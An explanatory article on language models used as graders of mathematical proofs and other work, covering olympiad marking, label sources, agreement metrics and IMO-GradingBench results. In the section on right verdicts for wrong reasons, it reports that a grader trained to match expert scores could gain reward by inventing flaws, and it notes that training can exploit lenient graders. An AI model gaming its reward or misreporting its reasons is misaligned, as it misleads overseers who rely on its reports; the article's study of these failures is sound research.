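# Language models as graders, and how their grading ability is tested

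## What a language-model grader does and why it needs testing

A language-model grader is a language model that marks work written by a person or another model. For example, it may score an essay or accept or reject a mathematical proof. AI developers rely on graders because expert marking is slow and expensive, and a developer comparing several models can easily have thousands of responses to mark. But graders make mistakes, so researchers test them on work whose correct marks are already known. Proofs are hard to grade because a proof can reach a true conclusion through an invalid argument.

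The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a two-day contest in which pre-university students write proofs for six problems worth up to 7 points each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how the company marked the language model's attempt at that year's contest. Claude Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each problem, without tools. For each problem, a model drafted a marking scheme (a list of the steps that earn or lose points), and Anthropic checked it against published solutions. Three models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, judged every solution separately. A solution counted as correct only if all three judged it correct, and all 24 passed. Human experts marked one solution per problem, the first in the packet, which Anthropic had specified in advance. They gave each one 7, for a total of 42 out of 42, above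 the gold-medal cutoff of 29.

The experts confirmed the panel's verdict on six solutions and did not check the other eighteen. With so few checks, even if 40% of the panel's acceptances had been wrong, six chosen at random would all have been correct about 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The true error rate was probably much lower. But the experts found no flawed proof among the six, so the checks don't show whether the panel would have caught one, and a grader that accepted everything would have had the same record.

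At the same Olympiad, another set of graders was too generous. NVIDIA officially entered a system built on its Nemotron 3 Ultra models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that IMO graders gave its six proofs 30 points out of 42, one above the gold cutoff. The system's own graders had given them about 32, as did a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that the researchers ran afterwards. The whole gap came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each and both sets of models gave more. The error was small, but models from four companies made it on the same two problems, and Moshkov and colleagues suspect a shared blind spot. If they are right, a larger panel of similar models would not have helped much.

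### What goes in and what comes out

Every grader receives a problem and a response to it. Some also receive a key, meaning a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gives its grader the problem, a correct solution and the candidate solution. The grader returns a score of 0, 1, 6 or 7, which the researchers compare with a human's. A grader with a key can look for known steps in the response, while a grader without one has to work out what a proof would need. Anthropic's panel had marking schemes, but the NVIDIA system's graders and the outside jury saw only the problem and the proof.

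A grader's output can be a verdict (correct or incorrect), a mark on a scale, a preference between two responses or a ranking of many. One system may use more than one of these. While NVIDIA's system was searching for a proof, its graders gave each attempt 1, 0.5 or 0 and wrote criticisms to guide the next round of attempts. To choose among the finished proofs, they switched to marks from 0 to 7.

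Some graders are reward models, which give each response a single number for its quality. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses in which people have picked the better one, adjusting the model until the one they picked tends to get the higher number. The number has no unit, so a score of 3.2 means little unless it is compared with the scores of other responses to the same question.

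A generative judge is a general language model prompted to write a verdict or score, usually after some reasoning. Its users can change the marking standard by rewriting the prompt, and they can read its reasons, though a right verdict may come with wrong reasons. The judge can return different verdicts on the same response from one run to the next, so a system may combine many judgments. Both IMO panels consisted of generative judges.

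Either kind of grader can help compare responses as well as mark them individually. Comparing can be easier, just as a teacher may know at once which of two essays is better but hesitate over the grade for either. However, some response always wins a comparison, even when all of them are wrong. Comparing every pair can also require many more judgments, with 120 for sixteen responses instead of the 16 needed to mark each one separately.

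### What an error costs

The harm from a grading error depends on how the mark is used. In evaluation, the mark counts towards a model's score. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade Claude Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects. If such a grader errs at random, harsh and lenient mistakes partly cancel over many questions, and the models may still be ranked in the right order. Consistent errors do not cancel, so a grader that is lenient towards one style of writing will favour every model that writes that way, and readers will not be able to detect this from the published ranking.

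Graders also choose among responses in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N responses to one problem and the system keeps the one the grader scores highest. False acceptances (flawed responses marked as correct) can do far more harm in this setting than their frequency suggests. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs for a hard problem and only one is correct. A grader that accepts the correct proof and one in ten of the others judges about 90% of the proofs correctly. But about ten of the eleven proofs it accepts are flawed, so picking one of them at random gives a flawed proof ten times in eleven.

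A false rejection, a correct response marked as flawed, usually costs less in a search of this kind. In NVIDIA's system, as Moshkov and colleagues explain, a false acceptance ends the search for a problem on an invalid proof, whereas a correct proof that the graders reject stays in the pool and may still win later. They therefore required 16 full-score judgments out of 16. On a test set of 300 proofs, that rule let through about 1% of the flawed ones and turned away 81% of the correct ones. Accepting 14 out of 16 instead raised false acceptances to 17%. (The outside jury of models decided which proofs counted as correct, so any mistakes it made are in these figures too.)

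In training, the grader's mark is used as a reward. The model writes many attempts, the grader marks them, and the training procedure makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. NVIDIA trained one of its Nemotron models to write proofs this way. If the grader accepts a certain kind of bad argument, training can teach the model to produce more of it, and the average reward will rise as though the proofs were improving.

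Human contests have a version of this problem. In *Against exploitable rubrics*, vEnhance (2024) criticizes marking schemes that reward contestants for something other than solving problems. Contestants who know that a scheme gives points for small observations may look for "easy crumbs" on a problem they have no hope of finishing. Students have to guess at the scheme from past contests, whereas a model in training gets a reward for every attempt, often over thousands of problems, and training can find what earns reward without any understanding of the grader.

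### Matching an answer and marking a proof

Some of this risk disappears when a problem has a short final answer. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a grader called AnswerAutoGrader by prompting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the final answer in a response and compare it with the correct one, but not to grade the reasoning. A language model is useful here because the same answer can be written in many ways. For example, a simple text comparison would miss that "all real numbers except −4" and "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)" are the same set.

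The researchers checked the grader against human marks on 800 solutions. It rejected 274 of the 275 people had marked wrong (99.6%) and accepted 517 of the 525 they had marked right (98.5%). By late 2025, a grader could do this narrow task nearly as well as a person.

The task leaves out the argument behind the answer, though. One of the problems that Luong and colleagues set is to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's model o3 tried functions of the form g(x) = ax + b. That gives b = 0 and a² = a + 20, so a is 5 or −4, and only 5 makes the function increasing. The model then concluded that g(x) = 5x was the unique solution. This is correct, but the model had checked only straight lines and had given no reason why a curve could not work. AnswerAutoGrader would have to accept the response, even though it would earn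 few or no points at an olympiad.

Many olympiad problems state the result to be proved, so the grader has no final answer to match. It has to decide whether each step follows from the ones before and whether the proof leaves out anything it needs. Models have been much worse at this than at matching answers. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-marked olympiad solutions, the best model that Luong and colleagues tested without a key chose the correct category out of four 54% of the time.

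A grader can still make errors when it has a reference solution. The same researchers built a second grader, ProofAutoGrader, which receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. In a proof that the human marker had given 0, it accepted a step that amounted to claiming that if A is at least B, and A is at least C, then B is at least C, which is false when A = 3, B = 1 and C = 2.

### The 0–7 scale, and a proof that only looks finished

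IMO marks run from 0 to 7, but the steps between them are very uneven. In *Guidance for problem captains*, written for the people who draw up marking schemes at another olympiad, Chen (2025) explains that 5 to 7 normally means "essentially solved" and 0 to 2 means "not solved". Marks of 3 and 4 are rare. This convention keeps a contestant's total close to seven times the number of problems solved. For the same reason, marks for parts of a solution often do not add up. On a two-part problem, for example, either half alone may be worth 2 points and both together 7. A post by vEnhance on Chen's blog gives the traditional meaning of most of the marks.

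| Mark | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| 7 | The problem is solved |
| 6 | A tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired |
| 5 | A small gap or mistake away from the centre of the argument |
| 3–4 | Rare; often unclear whether the problem is essentially solved |
| 2 | A lot of real progress |
| 1 | Significant progress, beyond the obvious |
| 0 | Special cases and routine work |

Graders can disagree even on a problem much easier than any at the IMO, such as proving that ab ≤ 1 for positive numbers a and b with a + b = 2.

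One contestant writes that a and b play the same role, so by symmetry the product is greatest when a = b. Then both are 1 and their product is 1, so ab ≤ 1. Another contestant substitutes b = 2 − a and gets ab = 2a − a² = 1 − (a − 1)². A square is never negative, so ab ≤ 1.

Both proofs correctly conclude that the product is greatest at a = b, but only the proof with the square establishes it. Symmetry means that swapping a and b leaves the product unchanged. If the greatest value occurred at a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, it would also occur at a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so symmetry alone doesn't force the two numbers to be equal. The same argument gives a false result for a² + b², which is also symmetric. At a = b = 1 it equals 2, which is its smallest value, while at a = 1.9 and b = 0.1 it equals 3.62. To repair the symmetry proof, the contestant would have to show that moving a and b closer together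 increases their product, which is nearly the whole problem.

Suppose two graders mark the symmetry proof. A lenient one gives it 6, because the conclusion is right, the maximum is in the right place, and the missing reason seems like a small gap. A strict one gives it 0, because the missing reason was the thing to be proved. The instructions that Luong and colleagues wrote for ProofAutoGrader support the strict grader, since they rule out 6 points for a solution with unjustified claims. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which covers several models' attempts at the 2026 IMO, also supports the strict grader. Its standard gives 7 only for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step is unproved.

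Chen notes that human grading also varies dramatically between contests and countries, both in how much credit is given for incomplete work and in how much is deducted for small errors, with the United States among the least generous. Some disagreements between graders are therefore about the standard, and a marking scheme can settle those. One of Chen's examples includes the line "0 points for the correct answer". A similar line here, giving no points for the claim that the maximum is at a = b, would leave the lenient grader little basis for awarding any, but it would not help a grader that mistook the symmetry argument for a valid proof.

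Asking the graders which of the two proofs is better could hide their disagreement. Both would probably choose the one with the square, and nobody would learn that one grader would give the other proof 6 out of 7.

Real graders have also missed a faulty appeal to symmetry. Moshkov and colleagues found that one of the 300 proofs in NVIDIA's test set depended on an invalid claim about rearranging columns by symmetry. An explicit counterexample showed that the proof's final result was wrong. Three Nemotron models had each judged the proof eight times and given it full marks every time, while the outside jury gave it 0.

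Agreement among those 24 judgments was not evidence that the proof was sound, and asking the same models again would probably have produced more agreement. To measure how often a grader makes this kind of mistake, researchers need a grader benchmark, which is a collection of responses, including flawed ones, with marks or preferences from a source they trust more than the grader. For example, IMO-GradingBench tests graders on marking proofs, and RewardBench tests them on choosing the better of two responses.

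## How a grader's marks are compared with human marks

Researchers test a grader against labels, which are marks or verdicts they treat as correct. A wrong label counts against a grader that judged the proof correctly, so the value of a test depends on where its labels come from.

### Where the labels come from

Most labels for proofs come from experts who mark proofs written by models. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains verdicts on 5,062 such proofs for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They saw the problem, the proof and any official solution, but not which model had written the proof. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason.

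The work took four weeks, and the judges could not spend hours on each proof. Partway through, the researchers began showing them a list of possible flaws generated by OpenAI's o4-mini. This could have biased the judges towards the model's verdicts, but the researchers found no significant change in how often o4-mini's verdicts matched the judges'. Judges could also decline a proof they found too convoluted, so the corpus may contain too few of the proofs that are hardest to mark.

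Experts can also lack relevant knowledge. On *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, second markers sometimes rejected a solution because they did not know that a result it cited was real and applied to the problem. Markers can also disagree more on finer scales. *RefGrader* (2025) avoids the 0–7 scale partly for this reason, and Luong and colleagues merged their experts' 0–7 marks into four categories. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts separately marked more than 40% of the solutions and discussed their disagreements.

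Mathematicians sometimes supply labels by correcting their own papers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 papers containing 109 errors that the mathematicians had later disclosed in revision notes. The papers may also contain errors that nobody has reported. If a grader finds one of those, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm, so the true number of false alarms may be lower than the measured number.

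Automatic checks can be much stricter than people. Lean, a formal language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. But most proofs are in ordinary language, and translating research mathematics into Lean can take experts months or years. The translation can also change the problem. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes two formal versions of a textbook exercise that were labelled faithful in a dataset, although both were false at n = 0. Checking only the final answer is easier but misses bad arguments. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as the right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

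Models can also produce labels by agreeing with one another. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to label new proofs for training a grader. A model analysed each proof many times, and further checks tested the flaws it reported. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survived these checks, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw survived, it received full marks. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training, and quality checks found that its labels matched expert judgement well.

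The weakness of using models to supply the labels is that different models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the model judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. A grader that makes the same mistakes as the labeling models therefore looks more accurate than it is. If a grader catches an error that all of those models missed, its correct mark is counted as wrong.

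Finally, researchers can plant errors in correct solutions, as *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did with olympiad proofs. They then know exactly what is wrong and where, but planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones models make. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compared the two kinds of error in answers drawn from databases. Checks by a model held back 70–90% of answers with planted errors, while the full system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced on its own. Part of the higher figure is general strictness, because the system also held back at least a third of the same answers before anyone altered them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a gap of more than 40 percentage points between how well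 models handled planted errors and natural ones.

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

The simplest measure of a grader is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the benchmark's labels. Suppose a benchmark has 200 proofs, 60 correct and 140 flawed. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) used a set with this mix to develop grading prompts. A grader that rejects every proof without reading it is right about the 140 flawed ones, so its accuracy is 70%.

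Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs that the grader accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. The grader that rejects everything gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The table compares it with two graders that do read the proofs.

| Grader | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
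|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 of 60 | 140 of 140 | 70% | 50% |
| Lenient | 54 of 60 | 98 of 140 | 76% | 80% |
| Strict | 36 of 60 | 126 of 140 | 81% | 75% |

The strict grader has higher accuracy, but the lenient grader has higher balanced accuracy. A developer who wants to keep only sound proofs would choose the strict grader, because 28% of the proofs it accepts are flawed (14 of 50), compared with 44% for the lenient grader (42 of 96). Balanced accuracy treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally serious, but one is often more serious than the other.

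Balanced accuracy also doesn't account for how rare correct proofs are. In the earlier example of 100 proofs, the grader that accepted the only correct proof and about ten flawed ones would have a balanced accuracy of about 95%.

### Measures for marks from 0 to 7

On a 0–7 scale, accuracy counts only the marks that exactly match the human marks and ignores how far off the others are. In this invented example, two graders mark the same six proofs.

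| Proof | Human mark | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 50% |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the grader's mark and the human mark. Grader A is off by one mark on three of the six proofs, so its mean absolute error is 3/6 = 0.5. Grader B is off by 6, 4 and 5 marks on three of the proofs, so its error is 15/6 = 2.5.

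Mean absolute error does not show whether a grader makes many small errors or a few large ones. A grader that is one mark off on each of seven proofs has an error of 1, and so does a grader that marks six proofs perfectly and gives the seventh 7 instead of 0. Mean absolute error also does not show whether a grader is lenient or harsh, so Ospanov and colleagues also report bias, the average of the grader's mark minus the human mark, which is positive for a lenient grader.

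Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes large errors more heavily and compares the total with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of proofs to which the human gave i and the grader gave j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the grader's marks were shuffled at random among the proofs. It equals the number of times the human gave i multiplied by the number of times the grader gave j, divided by the number of proofs. The weight w is 1/49 for an error of one mark and 1 for an error of seven. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling.

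For Grader A, the squared errors add up to 3, while shuffled marks would give 97 on average. The 49s cancel, so κ = 1 − 3/97 ≈ 0.97. For Grader B, the totals are 77 and 109, so κ ≈ 0.29.

Kappa depends heavily on how spread out the marks are. Suppose a human gives five proofs 0 and a sixth proof 1, while the grader gives 1 to a different proof and 0 to the rest. The grader is never more than one mark out, and its mean absolute error is only 0.33, yet its kappa is −0.2. A decent grader can therefore have a kappa near or below zero on a benchmark of very hard problems, where nearly every attempt earns 0 or 1.

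Pearson correlation measures how closely the grader's marks follow a straight line when plotted against the human marks. With x for the human marks, y for the grader's, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A grader's marks can correlate perfectly with human marks without being equal to them, as long as the two sets are related by a rising straight line. A grader that gave 4, 5, 6 and 7 to proofs that humans marked 1, 3, 5 and 7 would have a correlation of exactly 1. It would rank the proofs correctly, which is enough for choosing the best one, but it would give a failed proof more than half marks.

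The same two markers can seem to agree closely on one of these measures and much less on another. Two experts who marked the 48 proofs in Ospanov and colleagues' human-made set gave identical marks 58% of the time, with a mean absolute error of 0.62, a kappa of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.89.

Measuring self-consistency requires no human marks. Naik and colleagues have a grader judge each proof three times with the same prompt and measure the share of proofs that get the same verdict all three times. This share depends on the number of repeats. A grader that gives its usual verdict 90% of the time will give three identical verdicts on only 73% of proofs (0.9³ + 0.1³). A high share shows that a grader is consistent but not that it is correct, since a grader that rejects every proof would score 100%.

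### When the experts disagree

All measures that use human marks treat those marks as correct. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges mark about 10% of the Open Proof Corpus to check how reliable the marks were. The judges agreed on 90.4% of these proofs. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them.

If two judges each err with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. An agreement rate of 90.4% means (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so p ≈ 5%. A perfect grader would match only about 95% of one judge's verdicts, because it would disagree with the judge's mistakes. The real error rate may be higher, since two judges who overlook the same subtle error also agree.

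OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human verdicts on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, and on 90.8% when the researchers took the majority of five attempts. Dekoninck and colleagues describe this as human-level judging. The single-attempt score is about three proofs below the judges' 90.4%, a gap far too small to separate the model from the judges. As graders approach this level, the human verdicts become less useful for ranking them. A grader that catches an error the judge missed is counted as having wrongly rejected the proof, and a better grader may catch more of these errors.

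Experts agree less when they use a finer scale on harder material. On IMProofBench, where research-level solutions are marked from 0 to 3, two markers gave the same mark in 56.2% of comparisons and came within one mark in 89.6%. The chance-corrected agreement was 0.40. These figures come from only 18 questions, and the usual markers know their own questions better than the second markers did. Still, a grader that matched 60% of the marks on IMProofBench would be doing about as well as a second human, as would one that matched 90% on the Open Proof Corpus, despite the gap between their scores.

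### Model graders and experts in medicine and office work

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, tests models on health conversations. A grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether each response meets criteria such as seeking more context or referring an emergency. To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same kind of decision. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these physician decisions on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. Two to five physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

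HealthBench uses macro F1 to measure how well a grader agrees with physicians. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Each F1 score combines how often the grader is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would have 77% accuracy but a macro F1 of about 0.44.

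GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on a test of agreement with physicians' marks. On the same test, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Google's open model Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for the physicians, each of whom was compared with the others who judged the same case. A grader that predicts the typical physician's answer can match individual physicians better than they match one another, so the models' higher scores don't show that they know more medicine.

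Two graders that agree with physicians to a similar degree can still give different scores. When *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the score on the full benchmark was 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader. It was 11.6 points higher on the hard subset and 6.4 points lower on the consensus subset. The physicians had checked only the consensus criteria, which make up part of the full benchmark.

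Clearer cases might reduce disagreement among physicians, but probably only a little. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and that most of the variation was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

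*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes another OpenAI benchmark, built from professional tasks in 44 occupations. The tasks would take an expert seven hours on average, and the work produced includes slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

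Each judge's score is 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two judges' scores, averaged over the comparisons. It was 70.8% between pairs of experts and 65.7% between the grader and the experts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%, so agreement is better measured from 50% than from zero. Measured that way, the grader achieved about three-quarters of the agreement that experts had with one another.

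The grader's figure also excludes 12 tasks that it could not mark reliably, including some that required internet access. Both kinds of agreement were highest for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. The grader agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's strong models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for marking and offer the grader as a cheaper substitute.

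### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A grader can agree with every label and still misunderstand the proofs. For example, a proof that ab ≤ 1 might fail because it wrongly concludes from symmetry that a and b are equal. A grader might reject it because it thinks a could be negative, even though the problem requires both numbers to be positive. The verdict is right, but anyone who used this criticism to repair the proof would correct the wrong thing.

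A grader's verdicts alone do not show whether its reasoning is sound. Naik and colleagues found that one strict prompt brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but they could not tell whether the models were finding the errors or just rejecting almost everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers read the reasoning of one weak judge on puzzles and programming problems. They called 30–75% of its correct rejections "lucky" because its reasoning did not justify them.

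Training can make the problem worse. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their grader for giving a score close to the expert's. The reward did not depend on the flaws the grader listed, so the grader could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws.

Their remedy was meta-verification, which checks whether the flaws a grader reports are real and whether they justify its score. Experts rated the grader's written analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a right score supported by invented flaws would get little or no reward. The meta-verifier's average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so a test of scores alone would have missed the improvement. The 0.96 may be somewhat too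 high, though, because the grader was trained to raise the meta-verifier's ratings.

Another way to test a grader's reasons is to compare them with a list of known errors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses proofs that a program can check, and credits a model for rejecting a proof only if the model reports the same error as the program. Barkallah and colleagues used 16 research-level proofs, 13 of them flawed, with referees' reports that described 24 errors. A grader could reach 81% accuracy by rejecting all 16 proofs, without identifying any errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors in a single run, and roughly a quarter of its objections matched nothing in the reports. GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched, so these figures depend partly on its own judgement.

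Checking the flaws a grader lists does not help when it accepts a flawed proof and lists none. Catching these cases takes more attempts to find an error, so Shao and colleagues analysed each proof many times. Human labels are also less reliable for reasoning than for results. On IMProofBench, markers agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic.

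## How IMO-GradingBench tests the marking of Olympiad proofs

IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 proofs written by language models, each marked from 0 to 7 by a human expert. A grader sees the problem and the proof, without a key, and must put the proof into one of four categories. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in November 2025 as part of the IMO-Bench suite. The other two parts test problem-solving. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems with short answers, and IMO-ProofBench has 60 that require a full proof.

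### Where the proofs and marks come from

The proofs are attempts at the 30 harder problems in IMO-ProofBench, which make up five complete papers in the style of the IMO. Olympiad medallists wrote 18 of them for the benchmark. Another six come directly from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and the last six are 2024 IMO problems, disguised to make it harder for a model to recall a published solution. In one of the IMO problems, for example, a snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows while avoiding hidden monsters. In the disguised version, a player moves a stone across a board with 3,002 rows while avoiding cells that an opponent has secretly chosen.

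The benchmark's proofs come from Google DeepMind's work on a version of Gemini for the 2025 IMO, where it reached the gold-medal standard. During that work, experts marked attempts by many of the company's internal models at the 30 problems. The experts had guidelines for each problem and a general guide with only four marks: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for minor errors, 1 for some relevant results and 0 for nothing of value. They could also give any other whole number up to 7.

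Luong and colleagues then sorted the marks into four categories: Correct (7), Almost (4 to 6), Partial (1 to 3) and Incorrect (0). They describe the categories as roughly equal in size, but the balance is loose. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tested two graders on the full benchmark, and their results imply 300 Correct proofs, 162 Almost, 238 Partial and 300 Incorrect. (For instance, one grader was right about 30 more Almost proofs than the other, a difference of 18.52 percentage points, and 30/0.1852 ≈ 162.)

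The Almost category is also broader than its name suggests. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* reports 341 proofs with a mark of 6 or 7. If 300 of them had a 7, about 41 had a 6, and the other 120 or so proofs in the Almost category had a 4 or a 5.

Harder problems have fewer proofs marked Correct or Almost. A grader could therefore do better than random guessing by recognising hard problems and giving every attempt at them a low mark, without checking any steps.

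### From categories to a score

The grader gets short instructions to analyse the proof and then end with one word: correct, almost, partial or incorrect. "Almost" means the proof has minor errors, and "partial" means it has significant errors or omissions. A program reads the last word, and if it is not one of these four, a language model looks for the verdict.

The experts had more information than the grader does, including a marking scheme. Olympiad markers normally give a point for incomplete work only if the scheme lists that work. Without the scheme, a grader may analyse a proof correctly and still be unable to determine whether a lemma in it earns 1 point or none, so some confusion between Partial and Incorrect is unavoidable.

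Random guessing among the four categories gives an accuracy of 25%, whatever the mix of proofs, while answering "correct" every time gives about 30%.

Accuracy ignores how far off a wrong category is, so Luong and colleagues also report mean absolute error. They convert the grader's category back into a mark (7, 6, 1 or 0) and compare it with the expert's original mark. Calling a perfect proof "almost" gives an error of 1 point, and calling it "incorrect" gives an error of 7. The conversion also produces errors when the category is right.

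| Expert's mark | Right category | Mark for that category | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Correct | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | Almost | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | Almost | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | Almost | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | Partial | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Partial | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Partial | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Incorrect | 0 | 0 |

A proof marked 3 belongs in the Partial category, which is converted to a mark of 1, so a grader that correctly answers "partial" is still off by 2. Luong and colleagues therefore give the best possible score on the benchmark as 3.9%, not zero.

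The percentage is a share of the 7 available points. The documentation for HyperAgents, the code that Zhang and colleagues released, describes dividing the error by 7, and the counts of proofs fit this reading. The 120 or so proofs with a 4 or a 5 each add at least 1 point to a perfect grader's total error, so its average error must be at least 0.12 points. An error of 3.9% of 7 points is 0.27 points, which is above this minimum, whereas 0.039 points would be below it. By the same counts, a grader that called every proof "partial" would have an error of roughly 40%.

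### The results in 2025

Luong and colleagues tested five models. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures by subtracting the 3.9% error that even a perfect grader would have, then dividing the remaining error among the proofs that the model put in the wrong category.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Extra error per wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.0% | 20.2% | 2.5 points |
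| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 20.5% | 2.4 points |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 50.2% | 18.4% | 2.0 points |
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 47.3% | 25.2% | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 30.2% | 3.3 points |

OpenAI's o3 chose the right category most often. The gold-medal version of Gemini chose the wrong category more often than o3, but its mistakes were smaller, so it had the smallest average error, about 1.3 points per proof compared with 1.4 for o3.

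All five models did much better than chance, but even o3 put 46% of the proofs in the wrong category. It is hard to say how much of that is due to model error, because marking a proof is partly subjective. Markers may disagree, for example, over whether a proof justifies a claim in enough detail. Luong and colleagues say that olympiad markers are usually quite consistent with each other, but they give no agreement rate for their own experts. The results are also now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI and Google have both released much stronger models.

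### A later result, with a key

Few later scores on these proofs can be compared directly with those in the 2025 table. The public data include a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem, which researchers can show to the grader. Several researchers have also replaced the four categories with pass or fail, using different pass marks. Naik and colleagues count only a 7 as correct, whereas *Cost-Effective Automated Judging* also accepts a 6.

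Zhang and colleagues kept the four categories but gave the grader a key. Their grader was o4-mini, and they started from the prompt of ProofAutoGrader, which Luong and colleagues had written for marking IMO-ProofBench. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then repeatedly rewrote the grading program. The system tested each new version on marked proofs and was more likely to choose the better ones for further rewriting. After 200 rounds, the best version was 60.1% accurate on the full benchmark, compared with 56.1% for the original prompt.

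In 2025 o4-mini scored 47.3% without a key. The key probably explains much of the later rise to 56.1%, but the prompt also changed, and the model's reasoning settings may have changed too.

Most of the errors were in the middle of the scale. With the original prompt, the grader recognised 275 of the 300 Correct proofs but only 13 of the 162 Almost proofs, and it called 98 of the Almost proofs "correct". It recognised 47 of the 238 Partial proofs and called 137 of them "incorrect". The rewritten grader recognised 43 Almost proofs and 72 Partial proofs, but it recognised 18 fewer Correct proofs than the original.

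Some of this improvement may be specific to the benchmark. The rewriting added an instruction that 7s should be rare, with a target of about 30–40% of solutions. That suits IMO-GradingBench, where 30% of the proofs have a 7, but it would mislead a grader marking a set in which 5% or 80% of the proofs were correct. Zhang and colleagues also drew their training, validation and test proofs at random from the same 30 problems, so the test used new proofs but mostly familiar problems. The full benchmark includes the 200 proofs used for training and validation.

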